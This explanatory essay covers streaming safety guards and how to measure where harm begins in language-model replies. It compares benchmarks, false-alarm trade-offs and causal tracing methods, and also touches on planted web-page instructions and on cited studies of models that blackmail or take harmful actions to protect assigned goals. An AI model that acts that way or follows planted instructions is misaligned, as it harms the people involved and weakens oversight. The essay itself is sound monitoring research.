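In the car-theft reply, the forecast onset depends on the generator. After "Stealing a car is a crime", a model with safety training will usually refuse. "However" makes harmful help more likely, but the sentence could still continue "if you have lost your key, a locksmith can help". A model without safety training may be likely to comply from the start, which puts the forecast onset before the disclaimer. The prefix onset comes later with either model, because an offer of help does not yet include instructions for stealing a car.

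The reply about the former partner has no harmful word, and each sentence could appear in a harmless conversation. The harm lies in the combination of sentences and in the purpose that the prompt reveals. A judge that reads each sentence alone finds no onset. A judge that reads the text as it accumulates must decide how many facts make a plan, and two careful judges could reasonably choose different sentences as the onset. *PGuard* states that risks typically appear across phrases or passages, not in isolated tokens, so its guard can save computation by reporting a score only once every few tokens. If it reports every eighth token, an overlay may show the onset up to seven tokens late.

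The quoted insult has a prefix onset even though the full response is harmless. A judge that sees only "You are an idiot" may reasonably call it unsafe, then change its verdict after seeing the next words. Someone labelling finished responses can avoid this mistake by looking for an onset only in responses that are harmful as a whole. A live guard can't, because it has to colour "idiot" before the rest of the sentence is generated. *FreoStream* gives a similar example, where a guard may stop at "overdose" in "how to overdose" even though the text is about preventing overdoses.

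### Qwen's test set

To test how quickly Qwen3Guard-Stream detects harmful content, the Qwen team needed responses in which the starting point of that content was known. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators agree poorly on individual tokens, as they do on toxic spans in short posts. The team therefore split each response into sentences and asked people to identify the first one in which the content became unsafe or controversial. After discarding responses with inconsistent annotations, the team had 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included a model's reasoning before its answer.

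On the 813 ordinary responses, the guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86.0% of cases. When reasoning was included, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. The Qwen team considers harm harder to locate in reasoning because reasoning is informal and loosely structured, but these figures don't show how much harder, since the second measures speed in tokens rather than whether the flag fell in the right sentence.

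Sentence labels make the test more reliable but less precise. If the marked sentence has 30 words, a flag on any of them counts as a hit, so 86.0% is only weak evidence that the red begins at the right word. Discarding disputed responses probably also made the test easier, since people are most likely to disagree when harm builds up gradually, as in the reply about the former partner.

### A rule that always points at the first sentence

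Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence, and late if it came after. They chose the end because a marked sentence typically opens with neutral words, so its first token is a poor estimate of where the harm begins.

According to a footnote in the paper, the marked sentence is the first sentence of the response in 91% of cases. This figure makes it possible to score a trivial rule that flags the first token of every response.

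| System | First flag in the marked sentence | On time | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the first token of every response | 91% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 86.0% | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | not reported | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The 86.0% comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and the other figures for the two guards come from Kavumba and colleagues, who tested the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The trivial rule beats both guards on every measure available. It flags the marked sentence whenever that sentence comes first. In the other 9% of cases, it flags too early, which still counts as on time.

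Only about 73 of the 813 responses have any text before the marked sentence, so the total score depends little on the responses that test whether a guard can wait for harm to appear. A guard that found 94.5% of the first-sentence onsets and none of the later ones would also score 86%.

StreamGuard flagged about 22 more responses on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a lead of 2.7 percentage points, entirely because it missed fewer unsafe responses. Among the responses that each guard flagged at all, 97.4% of StreamGuard's flags were on time, compared with 97.6% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's. The comparison therefore does not show that forecasting harm made StreamGuard better at locating where the harm begins.

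All 813 responses are unsafe, so the test set cannot measure false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, is always 100%, even for the trivial rule. The F1 scores that Kavumba and colleagues report for this set, 97.5 for StreamGuard and 95.9 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, therefore depend only on recall. The set also contains no safe refusals of harmful requests, so it cannot show whether a guard is reacting to the response or only to a harmful prompt.

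Kavumba and colleagues partly fill this gap with the safe responses in XSTest. The 8B StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen's 8B guard 4.6%, so StreamGuard's extra detections did not come with more false alarms on that set. The smaller 3B StreamGuard did worse than Qwen's 4B guard, wrongly flagging 6.0% compared with 4.9%.

### Why the Streaming Content Monitor stops so early

Li and colleagues report that the Streaming Content Monitor stops a harmful response after 18% of its tokens on average. It stops about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and more than 80% within the first 30%. Yet in FineHarm, the dataset used to train it, the words labelled harmful are spread roughly evenly throughout the responses.

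These findings are compatible because the monitor stops after only a few flags. The 7B version stops at the fourth token that scores at least 0.7. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words are labeled harmful. If those words were scattered at random, the fourth would come after about 12 words on average (4/0.328). These responses average about 416 words, so a perfect monitor would stop after roughly 3% of the response.

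The actual figure of 18% is later than an even spread would suggest. One reason is that harmful words come in clusters, since FineHarm labels them only inside harmful sentences, which make up 46% of the sentences in these responses. If harmful sentences were scattered at random, the fourth harmful word would come after about 7% of an average response. Some responses also begin with a long harmless passage, and even 12 words are a large share of a short response. The monitor may also miss some of the early harmful words.

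Harmful words can be spread evenly across a dataset even if they are concentrated in one part of each response. For example, if one 100-word response is harmful only in its first half and another only in its second, their harmful words together cover every position equally, but the harmful content begins at 0% of the way through the first response and 50% of the way through the second.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the harmful content clearly starts late. The user asks a model to sort four numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast. The model agrees to everything and completes the tasks in order. FineHarm's labels mark the email instructions as harmful, but not the poem. A forecast of harm could already be high at the opening "Sure, I can help you with those tasks!", because the harmful request is in the prompt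 and the model has agreed to it. Highlighting tokens by that forecast would colour the whole poem red.

The monitor also seems to use cues that its labels ignore. Li and colleagues describe a response that says poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a guide for people determined to do it. FineHarm labels only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so "However" counts as harmless. The researchers report that the monitor still responds to such turning points, which is plausible because its training also pushes it to anticipate how the response will end.

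The stopping point shows when enough flags have accumulated, which can differ from where the harm began. To compare the two more directly, Fang and colleagues used their 300 marked responses. They measured how far into each response a guard first intervened, as a fraction of the response's length, and compared the distribution of these positions with that of the words marked as the start of harm. NExT-Guard's interventions were distributed similarly to the marked onsets. The 7B Streaming Content Monitor and the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream intervened near the beginning of responses more often than harm was marked as starting there.

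Fang and colleagues attribute the early interventions to guards being too sensitive to keywords. They may be right, but neither competing guard was trained to find the first explicitly risky word. If the annotators marked only the harmful instructions, a guard that correctly flags a harmful offer of help before them will appear to intervene too early. The researchers also chose responses whose unsafe parts were easy to locate, which favours a method that responds to individual risky words. Similar distributions of intervention and onset positions do not prove that the guard intervened at the right point in each response. The distributions would match exactly if it intervened 10% of the way through a response whose harmful content began at 40%, and 40% of the way through one whose harmful content began at 10%.

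### Early flags and false alarms

A developer can usually make a guard react earlier by lowering its threshold or changing its training target, but the guard will then also flag more safe responses. For example, Kavumba and colleagues trained three versions of StreamGuard, one each on the highest, average and lowest rollout score. The version trained on the highest score flagged 95.1% of the unsafe responses on time, compared with 92.6% for the version trained on the average, but it raised the most false alarms on XSTest. The version trained on the lowest score raised the fewest false alarms, but it flagged only 82.5% of the unsafe responses on time and another 9.0% late.

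The forecast onset also depends partly on which model generated the rollouts used to train the guard. When an 8B Llama 3 generated all the rollouts, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the safe XSTest responses. With a 7B Qwen2.5, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%.

A tester can compare guards fairly by giving each the same limit on false alarms. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) does this with the 813 Qwen responses. It sets each guard's threshold to flag at most 5% of 1,703 safe responses, then repeats the test with a limit of 1%.

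They compared three guards for small models: the 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Stream, SingProbe, and their own guard, ToRA. SingProbe, which Ant Group's Sing Team presents in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), is a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's hidden states. ToRA adds small trainable components to the generator's upper layers and uses them to calculate a safety score alongside each new token. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 5% limit and the second is for the 1% limit.

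| Guard | Unsafe responses detected | First flag in the marked sentence | Median delay in tokens | Safe BeaverTails responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 84.7% / 61.0% | 77.1% / 43.3% | 7 / 17 | 8.6% / 1.9% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% / 48.5% | 61.5% / 37.0% | 7 / 12 | 4.8% / 1.3% |
| ToRA | 83.6% / 59.5% | 75.6% / 50.2% | 5 / 8.3 | 8.3% / 1.8% |

Under the stricter limit, the Qwen guard placed its first flag in the marked sentence in fewer than half of the responses, and its median delay more than doubled. ToRA reacted sooner, perhaps partly because it needs only one token above the threshold, while the Qwen guard needs two flagged tokens in a row. The last column shows that a limit set on one collection of safe responses may not hold on another. The comparison cannot include the trivial first-sentence rule, because that rule flags every safe response.

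When most responses are safe, even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged responses are safe too. If 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, the Qwen guard at the 5% limit would correctly flag about 85 and wrongly flag 495, so only 15% of the flagged responses would contain any harm to locate. At the 1% limit, it would correctly flag 61 and wrongly flag 99, which raises that share to 38%, but it would miss 39 unsafe responses instead of 15.

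Zibakhsh and colleagues also show that a detector can classify complete responses accurately but still miss most unsafe ones during streaming. They trained one version of ToRA only on labels at the end of each prompt and response, and another with up to 128 additional labelled positions per response. Both had an F1 of about 81.5 on complete responses. But at the 5% limit, the first detected only 19.9% of unsafe responses during streaming, while the second detected 83.5%. The extra labels came from onsets that Qwen3Guard-Stream had located. In a small trial without those onsets, ToRA still detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5.

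A second check can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. In FreoStream, when the streaming guard flags a response, a verifier predicts a summary of the rest, reasons about the whole response and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both the guard and the verifier classify it as unsafe. On four collections of sensitive but harmless requests answered by GPT-4o, this lowered the average rate of wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2%. On a separate set of disguised harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

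The verifier works while the generator continues, so the final decision comes some tokens after the first flag. An overlay could show the first flag in a provisional colour and turn it red only if the verifier confirms it. If the verifier correctly predicted that "You are an idiot" was the start of a quotation, "idiot" would not turn red.

### Newer onset benchmarks

The *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises existing tests because the harm in most unsafe responses starts near the beginning, so a guard can do well by reacting to the prompt or to the first few words. The Sing Team also inspected FineHarm's word labels by hand and found many errors. The team argues that labels for isolated tokens are unstable because harm often depends on combinations of words.

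Its own benchmark, SingStreamBench, has 210 manually verified examples, and a larger version has 2,428. A language model judged each sentence of a response together with everything before it, and the onset is the start of the first sentence that made the text unsafe. In the reply about the former partner, this method could place the onset at the sentence that completes the plan, even though that sentence is harmless on its own.

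Some examples put background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part, as in the car-theft reply. Others mix one harmful question with several harmless ones. The benchmark also includes safe refusals of harmful requests, and responses that begin like unsafe ones but continue safely. A guard that reacts to the prompt or to a suspicious opening will raise false alarms on these safe responses.

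The Sing Team uses token-level AUC to measure how well a guard locates unsafe content. This is the probability that a randomly chosen token from the unsafe part of a response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe token. A perfect guard scores 1. A guard that always marks harm as beginning at the first token gives every token the same score, so it gets 0.5.

| Guard | SingStreamBench | Larger version | FineHarm |
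|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict mode | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Probe trained with the response's label on every token | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

SingProbe and the Qwen guard tie on FineHarm but are 0.09 apart on SingStreamBench. The two probes in the table use the same generator and training data. SingProbe's training gives more weight to tokens that already score high, so harmless openings of unsafe responses count for less. This weighting improved its token-level AUC on all three sets. A third probe, Kelp, was slightly better than SingProbe at separating safe responses from unsafe ones on SingStreamBench (0.994 against 0.992), but its token-level AUC was only 0.909. A guard can therefore classify whole responses better and still be worse at locating the harm. Token-level AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how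 many tokens late the first flag will be.

*SentGuard* introduces StreamSafe, which labels harm sentence by sentence in both reasoning and answers. StreamSafe measures the share of unsafe responses that a guard flags within the first one, two, four or six sentences, and the share of safe responses that it flags at any point. The 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 36.9% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 12.6% of safe ones at any point. Llama Guard 3 flagged 74.8% of unsafe responses within two sentences, but its speed is of little use because it also flagged 59.4% of safe ones.

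The count of how much text precedes a flag starts at the beginning of the response, not where the harm begins. If the harm begins in the fourth sentence, a flag in the first counts as a quick success, even though an overlay would highlight three harmless sentences. The false-alarm rate does not include this error because it covers only responses that are safe throughout.

The choice of benchmark can also change which guard looks best. In Zibakhsh and colleagues' tests, the 0.6B Qwen guard detected more unsafe responses than SingProbe on Qwen's test set when both were allowed the same rate of false alarms. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe separated safe from unsafe responses better, with an AUC of 98.6% against the Qwen guard's 94.5%. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model annotated SingStreamBench's onsets and SingProbe's training data, so the probe may have learned that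 model's way of labeling where harm begins.

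## What a highlighted output shows about the cause of harm

Even if a guard flags exactly the right token, the highlighting does not show why the generator wrote something harmful there. To prevent the next harmful response, a developer needs to know the source of this one, and "source" can mean at least five things.

### Five meanings of "source"

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes "You are a stupid idiot".

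| Meaning of "source" | Question about the reply | What a toxicity overlay shows |
|---|---|---|
| Offending words | Which words make it insulting? | Words that raised a classifier's score, or that people would probably mark |
| Turning point | At which token did an insult become likely? | At most a forecast, which may come from other models' continuations |
| Prompt | Which part of the prompt led to the insult? | Nothing about the chatbot, though it may show what the guard reacted to |
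| Internal state | Which part of the chatbot's calculation produced it? | Nothing |
| Training data | Which training texts made it likely? | Nothing |

Highlighting gives direct evidence of which words are offensive, although the classifier can mark a word wrongly, as when it colours "gay" red in "I am a gay man". It gives only partial evidence of where the output turned towards harm. A running score can show when the text so far became harmful, according to the definition of onset that the guard model learned, but an earlier word that nobody would mark may already have made harm likely.

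### Why different causes can produce the same colours

The argument for this limit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An external classifier computes its scores only from the text it receives.
2. Different causes can lead a generator to write the same text.
3. The classifier therefore gives that text the same scores, and the overlay gives it the same colours, whatever the cause.

A classifier that receives only the chatbot's reply gives "idiot" the same score regardless of why the chatbot produced it. The insult could have at least four explanations. A user may have asked the chatbot to translate an insult from French. A web page it read may have contained an instruction to abuse customers. The developer may have trained it on abusive chat logs. Or the chatbot may normally be polite, and the software may have happened to pick a very unlikely token.

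In terms of probability, if C is the cause, T the text and S the scores computed from it, then

P(C | T, S) = P(C | T).

A reader who has the text learns nothing more about the cause of harm from the toxicity scores. The text itself can be evidence of the cause. For example, a reply that begins "The French sentence means" suggests a translation request. Highlighting may help a busy moderator find the relevant passage, but the moderator still has to infer the cause by reading it.

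A guard model that also receives the prompt can recognise the translation request, but it will miss the instruction on the web page if the tool passes it only the user's message. If the chatbot trained on abuse and the unlucky polite one receive the same prompt and write the same reply, the guard's input is identical for both. Repeating the prompt would help to tell them apart. If the abusive chatbot insults one customer in ten and the polite one insults one in 10,000, then in 100 new replies the first would produce about ten insults and the second would probably produce none.

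### Whether a probe on the generator escapes the argument

The first premise covers only external classifiers, so it seems not to apply to a probe such as SingProbe, which reads the generator's own hidden states. The abusive chatbot and the polite one have different weights, so the same sentence produces different hidden states in each, and a probe might detect the difference. The premise does apply to NExT-Guard, because the features it uses for flagging come from a guard model.

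However, the hidden states of any one model depend only on its weights and on the tokens it processes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the calculation in one layer as

xᵢ^(ℓ+1) = xᵢ^ℓ + MLP(xᵢ^ℓ + Att(xᵢ^ℓ)),

where xᵢ^ℓ is the vector for token i at layer ℓ. Att is the attention step, and MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Nothing in the formula records who wrote a token.

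Suppose a developer pastes an insult that another model wrote into a transcript as the chatbot's reply, then runs the chatbot's network over it. Apart from rounding differences, the hidden states and the probe's score are the same as if the chatbot had written the insult itself. The score therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot produced the insult.

Hidden states determine the probability of the next token, so they contain information about what the generator is likely to write, but a probe trained on toxicity labels is not designed to extract it. An accurate probe shows that toxicity is predictable from the hidden states, but the generator may not use the same information when it computes the next word. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Testing whether the turning point, the prompt or the training data caused the harm also requires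 an intervention.

### Resampling to find where a response turned

To test whether a token changed the course of a response, a researcher can keep everything before it, put another likely token in its place and let the generator continue. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, do this at every position. They consider up to ten alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracts the outcome of each continuation, such as the final answer to a question. If oₜ,w is the distribution of outcomes after choosing token w at position t, the distribution before the choice is

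oₜ = Σ_w P(w | prefix) × oₜ,w.

A forking token is one whose replacement by a likely alternative would lead to very different outcomes.

In the reply about car theft, suppose that after "Stealing a car is a crime." the generator chooses "However" with probability 0.3, "I" with 0.5 and "If" with 0.2, and that 80% of the continuations after "However" are harmful, 2% after "I" and 10% after "If". Before the choice, the risk of a harmful reply is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.27. Choosing "However" raises it to 0.80. By the time the generator reaches "remove", the first word of the method, the risk may already be 0.99. An overlay based on human marks would highlight "remove" but not "However", although "However" did far more to determine how the reply ended.

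Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 examples each. In one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until token 34, when the model wrote the wrong name as its first step. From then on, it almost always gave the wrong answer. Some forking tokens were less obvious. In a maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

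A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the examples of a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions and 7% of short stories, but none in a coin-flip task. This test covers only the path that the model actually took. On average, a response had an estimated 13% to 33% chance, depending on the task, of reaching its end without sampling an alternative token that would greatly change the outcome. For coin flips, the chance was only 20%. A response can therefore look stable along its own path even though sampling a different token would have greatly changed the outcome.

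They display some results as coloured text, with yellow for a low probability of a change at that token and red for a high one. This overlay does give evidence about the turning point, because its colours come from intervening on the generator. It requires about a million generated tokens for each response, so it suits investigating a serious incident better than live moderation. They did not measure toxicity in any of the seven tasks, and the stories had to end in one of two prescribed ways, so it remains unclear how often a toxic response has a single turning point. StreamGuard estimates a similar quantity with much less computation, but it is trained on four other models' continuations.

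*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* describes a recent test in which one token had a very large effect.

In this 2026 paper, researchers inserted a one-token answer into a model's output. The token stood for either a harmful action or a refusal, and the model then acted through one of two simulated tools. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful token, compared with about 3% after the refusal token. Because these tokens explicitly stood for a decision, the result does not show that an ordinary word like "However" has as much effect.

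Resampling can also show that a suspicious passage had little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which a model writes out its reasoning and may then blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would likely take as the motive, had little causal effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. They also found that inserting text the model would not have written itself had small, unstable effects compared with resampling, which supports Bigelow and colleagues' choice to test only likely alternatives. The effect of removing a sentence is also harder to measure because the model may make the same point again later.

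### Removing parts of the prompt

The deletion methods that explain a classifier's score can also explain a generator's output if the researcher measures a different quantity. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove parts of the material supplied with a question, usually whole sentences, and measure how the probability of the original response changes. If v records which sentences remain and f(v) is the probability of the response, they fit the formula

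log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d.

ContextCite's formula works like LIME's, with sentences in place of words, but ContextCite samples the subsets uniformly and penalises large weights so that most of them become zero. The penalty works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered copies of a 98-sentence context were enough.

A guard's attribution scores could not replace this measurement, because a guard may give a high score to the word "bomb" in a prompt even though the generator would have written the same reply without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish sentences that cause a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, the sentence caused the statement but does not support it, so a tool that looks for supporting evidence may find nothing.

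In tests with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies of the context to match or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity in meaning. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi. In a separate test, instructions planted in the context changed the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It would therefore be a good way to check whether a web page caused a chatbot's insult, although the experiments did not measure toxicity.

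When ContextCite explains one statement within a longer response, it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, which can hide some of the prompt's influence. Once a reply has reached "here is how. First,", the next words may be almost as likely without the user's request, because the reply so far already implies that request. The request could still have caused the whole reply by making that opening likely. To measure the prompt's full effect, a developer can use the probability of the complete response, or remove part of the prompt and generate new responses.

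### How far the prompt determines the harm

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of about 6,000 prompts to each of seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their original datasets. A language model judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and classified only 3.66% of the responses as harmful.

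The prompt labels and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. Agreement was low mostly because 53% of prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of responses were labelled harmful, so it could not have exceeded about 51%. It therefore doesn't show that the prompt hardly matters. The published figures imply that about 97% of the harmful responses in this collection followed prompts labelled malicious, although at least 93% of the responses to such prompts were safe.

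Whether a prompt drew a harmful response often depended on which model answered it. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18 of these (3.5%). For 159 prompts, exactly one model responded harmfully. Each model answered each prompt only once, so if the sampling was random, some of these differences may be due to chance. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. "Malicious" meant a harmful request in one dataset and an attempt to override the model's instructions in two others. Two people checked 1,050 of the response labels, and both agreed with the judge on 90% of them.

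The response contained much of the information about harm that the prompt lacked. The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with their full responses and used AUPRC to measure how well they ranked harmful responses above safe ones. The best, based on Llama Guard 3, scored 0.885 with the response and 0.052 without it. The other four scored 0.65 to 0.71 with the response and 0.38 to 0.51 without it. A classifier trained only on prompts might have scored higher without the response. With just the first 30% of each response, the five reached about 85% to 95% of their full scores. The early part of a response therefore predicts harm well, probably because many replies open by refusing or agreeing. This does not show that the opening causes the harm, because the prompt and the generator's training may already have determined how the reply would begin.

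### Wording that precedes toxic output

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) looked for the kinds of words and sentences in a prompt that lead to toxic output. They gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to seven models and scored the outputs with Perspective API. For the basic version of Mistral 7B, the "toxicity probability" was 99.5% with toxic prompts and 21.7% with non-toxic ones. They describe this measure as an average score, but 99.5% is higher than the 0.86 they report as the model's expected maximum score, so it is more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic output. The non-toxic prompts were not edited versions of the toxic ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any particular word.

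Zhang and colleagues then used integrated gradients to find the most influential prompt tokens. Nouns made up 25% of these tokens, more than any other part of speech, and verbs made up 14%. About a third of the tokens were the grammatical root of a sentence, usually its main verb. They conclude that nouns and short, direct clauses encourage toxic output.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The analysis covered only prompts whose outputs scored at least 0.8, so it cannot show whether nouns were just as prominent in prompts with harmless outputs. It also did not compare the 25% with the share of nouns in the prompts as a whole. The figure for roots may come partly from the method, because a parser gives every sentence a root, and a short fragment has few other words. A better test would be to write the same prompt with and without a given noun, or as a short command and a longer request,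 and compare the outputs.

### Changing the generator's internal state

Lee and colleagues tested whether a direction in the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium affects toxic output. They trained a probe on labelled comments, and it identified toxic ones with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights W define a direction in the space of hidden states. While the model was generating text, the researchers subtracted a multiple of W from the hidden state in the last layer:

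x ← x − αW.

On 1,199 prompts chosen because they produce extremely toxic continuations, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased only from 21.7 to 23.6. The direction therefore had a causal effect on toxicity, and general damage to the model is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, which they explained largely by lower activity in a small set of neurons that promote toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. Setting the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction in each original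 model to their average activity after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma 2. Most of the effect came from small changes spread over many other neurons, so a display of a few "toxic neurons" would omit most of the mechanism.

Subtracting the probe's direction reduced toxicity in all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Detoxify score fell from 0.496 to 0.335, but perplexity rose from about 7 to 15, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop in toxicity. These experiments measure averages over many prompts. To find out whether the direction contributed to one particular insult, a developer would have to rerun that prompt with and without the subtraction and compare the probability of the insult.

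Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used pairs of similar prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran a model on the harmful prompt, replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the harmless one, and measured

IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_swapped − P_harmless|,

where each P is the set of probabilities for the next token. A positive result means that the swap moved these probabilities towards those for the harmless prompt. In six models of 1B to 7B parameters, the effect was largest in the late layers, mainly in the MLP blocks, and in the last quarter of the prompt's tokens. The researchers conclude that harmful generation arises there.

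The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. A transformer computes the next token from the last position, so late changes near the end of the prompt should affect the output most, whether or not the subject is harmful. The effect of the swaps was also close to zero in the middle layers and negative in the last one, which suggests that the swaps were incomplete in some way. If a swap replaced every hidden state at one layer, all later calculation would match the harmless run, and the effect should be complete at any layer. Finally, the formula measures a change in word probabilities, not in harm. In the bomb example, one swap changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word is a refusal or an instruction.

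### Tracing a response to training data

The most direct test of a training document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is impractical for a large model. An influence function estimates the result from gradients. For a document d and a response y, the estimated effect of giving d slightly more weight in training is

−∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where L(y) and L(d) are the model's losses on the response and the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on d would make y more likely. H has a row and a column for every parameter in the model, so the calculation is very expensive. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

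OLMoTrace instead searches for matching text in the public training data of OLMo, a family of language models. It compares a response with all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest OLMo model and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the data. It highlights those made of the rarest combinations of tokens, so it may leave out a short insult made of common words. For an average response of 458 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds, and the tool keeps at most 23 stretches before merging any that overlap. Stronger colours mean that the matching documents are more relevant to the conversation as a whole.

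These highlights do not measure toxicity, though they look like a toxicity overlay, and they do not come from an intervention. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having caused the output. "You are a stupid idiot" probably appears in many training documents, and removing any one of them would hardly change the model. A model may also have learned an idea from a document that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed the variables in a snippet, OLMoTrace could still match pieces of seven tokens well, but for pieces longer than 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first.

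Comparing two versions of a model gives coarser but more direct evidence about training. Using the same toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 98.8% for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 62.8% for the version further trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 99.5% and 79.3%. The additional training probably caused most of these reductions, but the comparison cannot identify which training examples were responsible.
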